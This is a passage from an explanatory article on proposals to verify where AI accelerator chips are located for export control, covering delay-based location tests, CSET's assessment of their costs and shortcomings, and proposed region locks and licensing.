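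The association may still be right about scale. Fleet Intelligence helps customers who want to know where their chips are, but a smuggler would not use it. Getting truthful answers from unwilling owners worldwide is a harder problem, and Nvidia could have been confident about the software without having solved that problem.

Trade associations wrote a letter asking for proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replied that this is a catch-22, because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. The group also cites working prototypes on H100s, and quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". A prototype is good evidence that chips can report their location when nobody tampers with them, but weaker evidence that the system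 would catch a determined smuggler.

### Locating a chip is not limiting it

The most promising way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away.

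A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The test also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, because another machine with a copy of the key could answer in its place.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". CSET also wants physical inspections to follow up leads, which presumably explains some of the difference.

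CSET compared methods for tracking chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It preferred timed signals backed by inspections over video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail in their chips. Inspections alone would become expensive as the number of chips grew. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before the government mandates any of them. It also suggests having an independent organization run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

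CSET thinks location verification would generate leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers, but that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

Those shortcomings would matter more if location verification had to limit what a chip could do. Even when it fails, it can give investigators leads. If 1,000 accelerators that should be in Malaysia stop responding, investigators know which buyer to visit. The test doesn't slow the accelerators down, so they can meanwhile train a model at full speed in China. A fixed ceiling, by contrast, has to hold without any investigator for as long as the chip is in use.

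Successful location tests therefore provide little evidence that a ceiling would hold. An H100 can give a signed, accurate report of its location while its links run at whatever speed the firmware allows. Nor does keeping an H800's links at or below 400 GB/s show which country the chip is in.

Some proposals would require chips to have a lock as well as a way to report their location. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Foster told Reuters about a plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper license, and said in November 2026 that a stricter bill would follow in the new year. That bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The lock would have to withstand an owner who can attack it in private for years.
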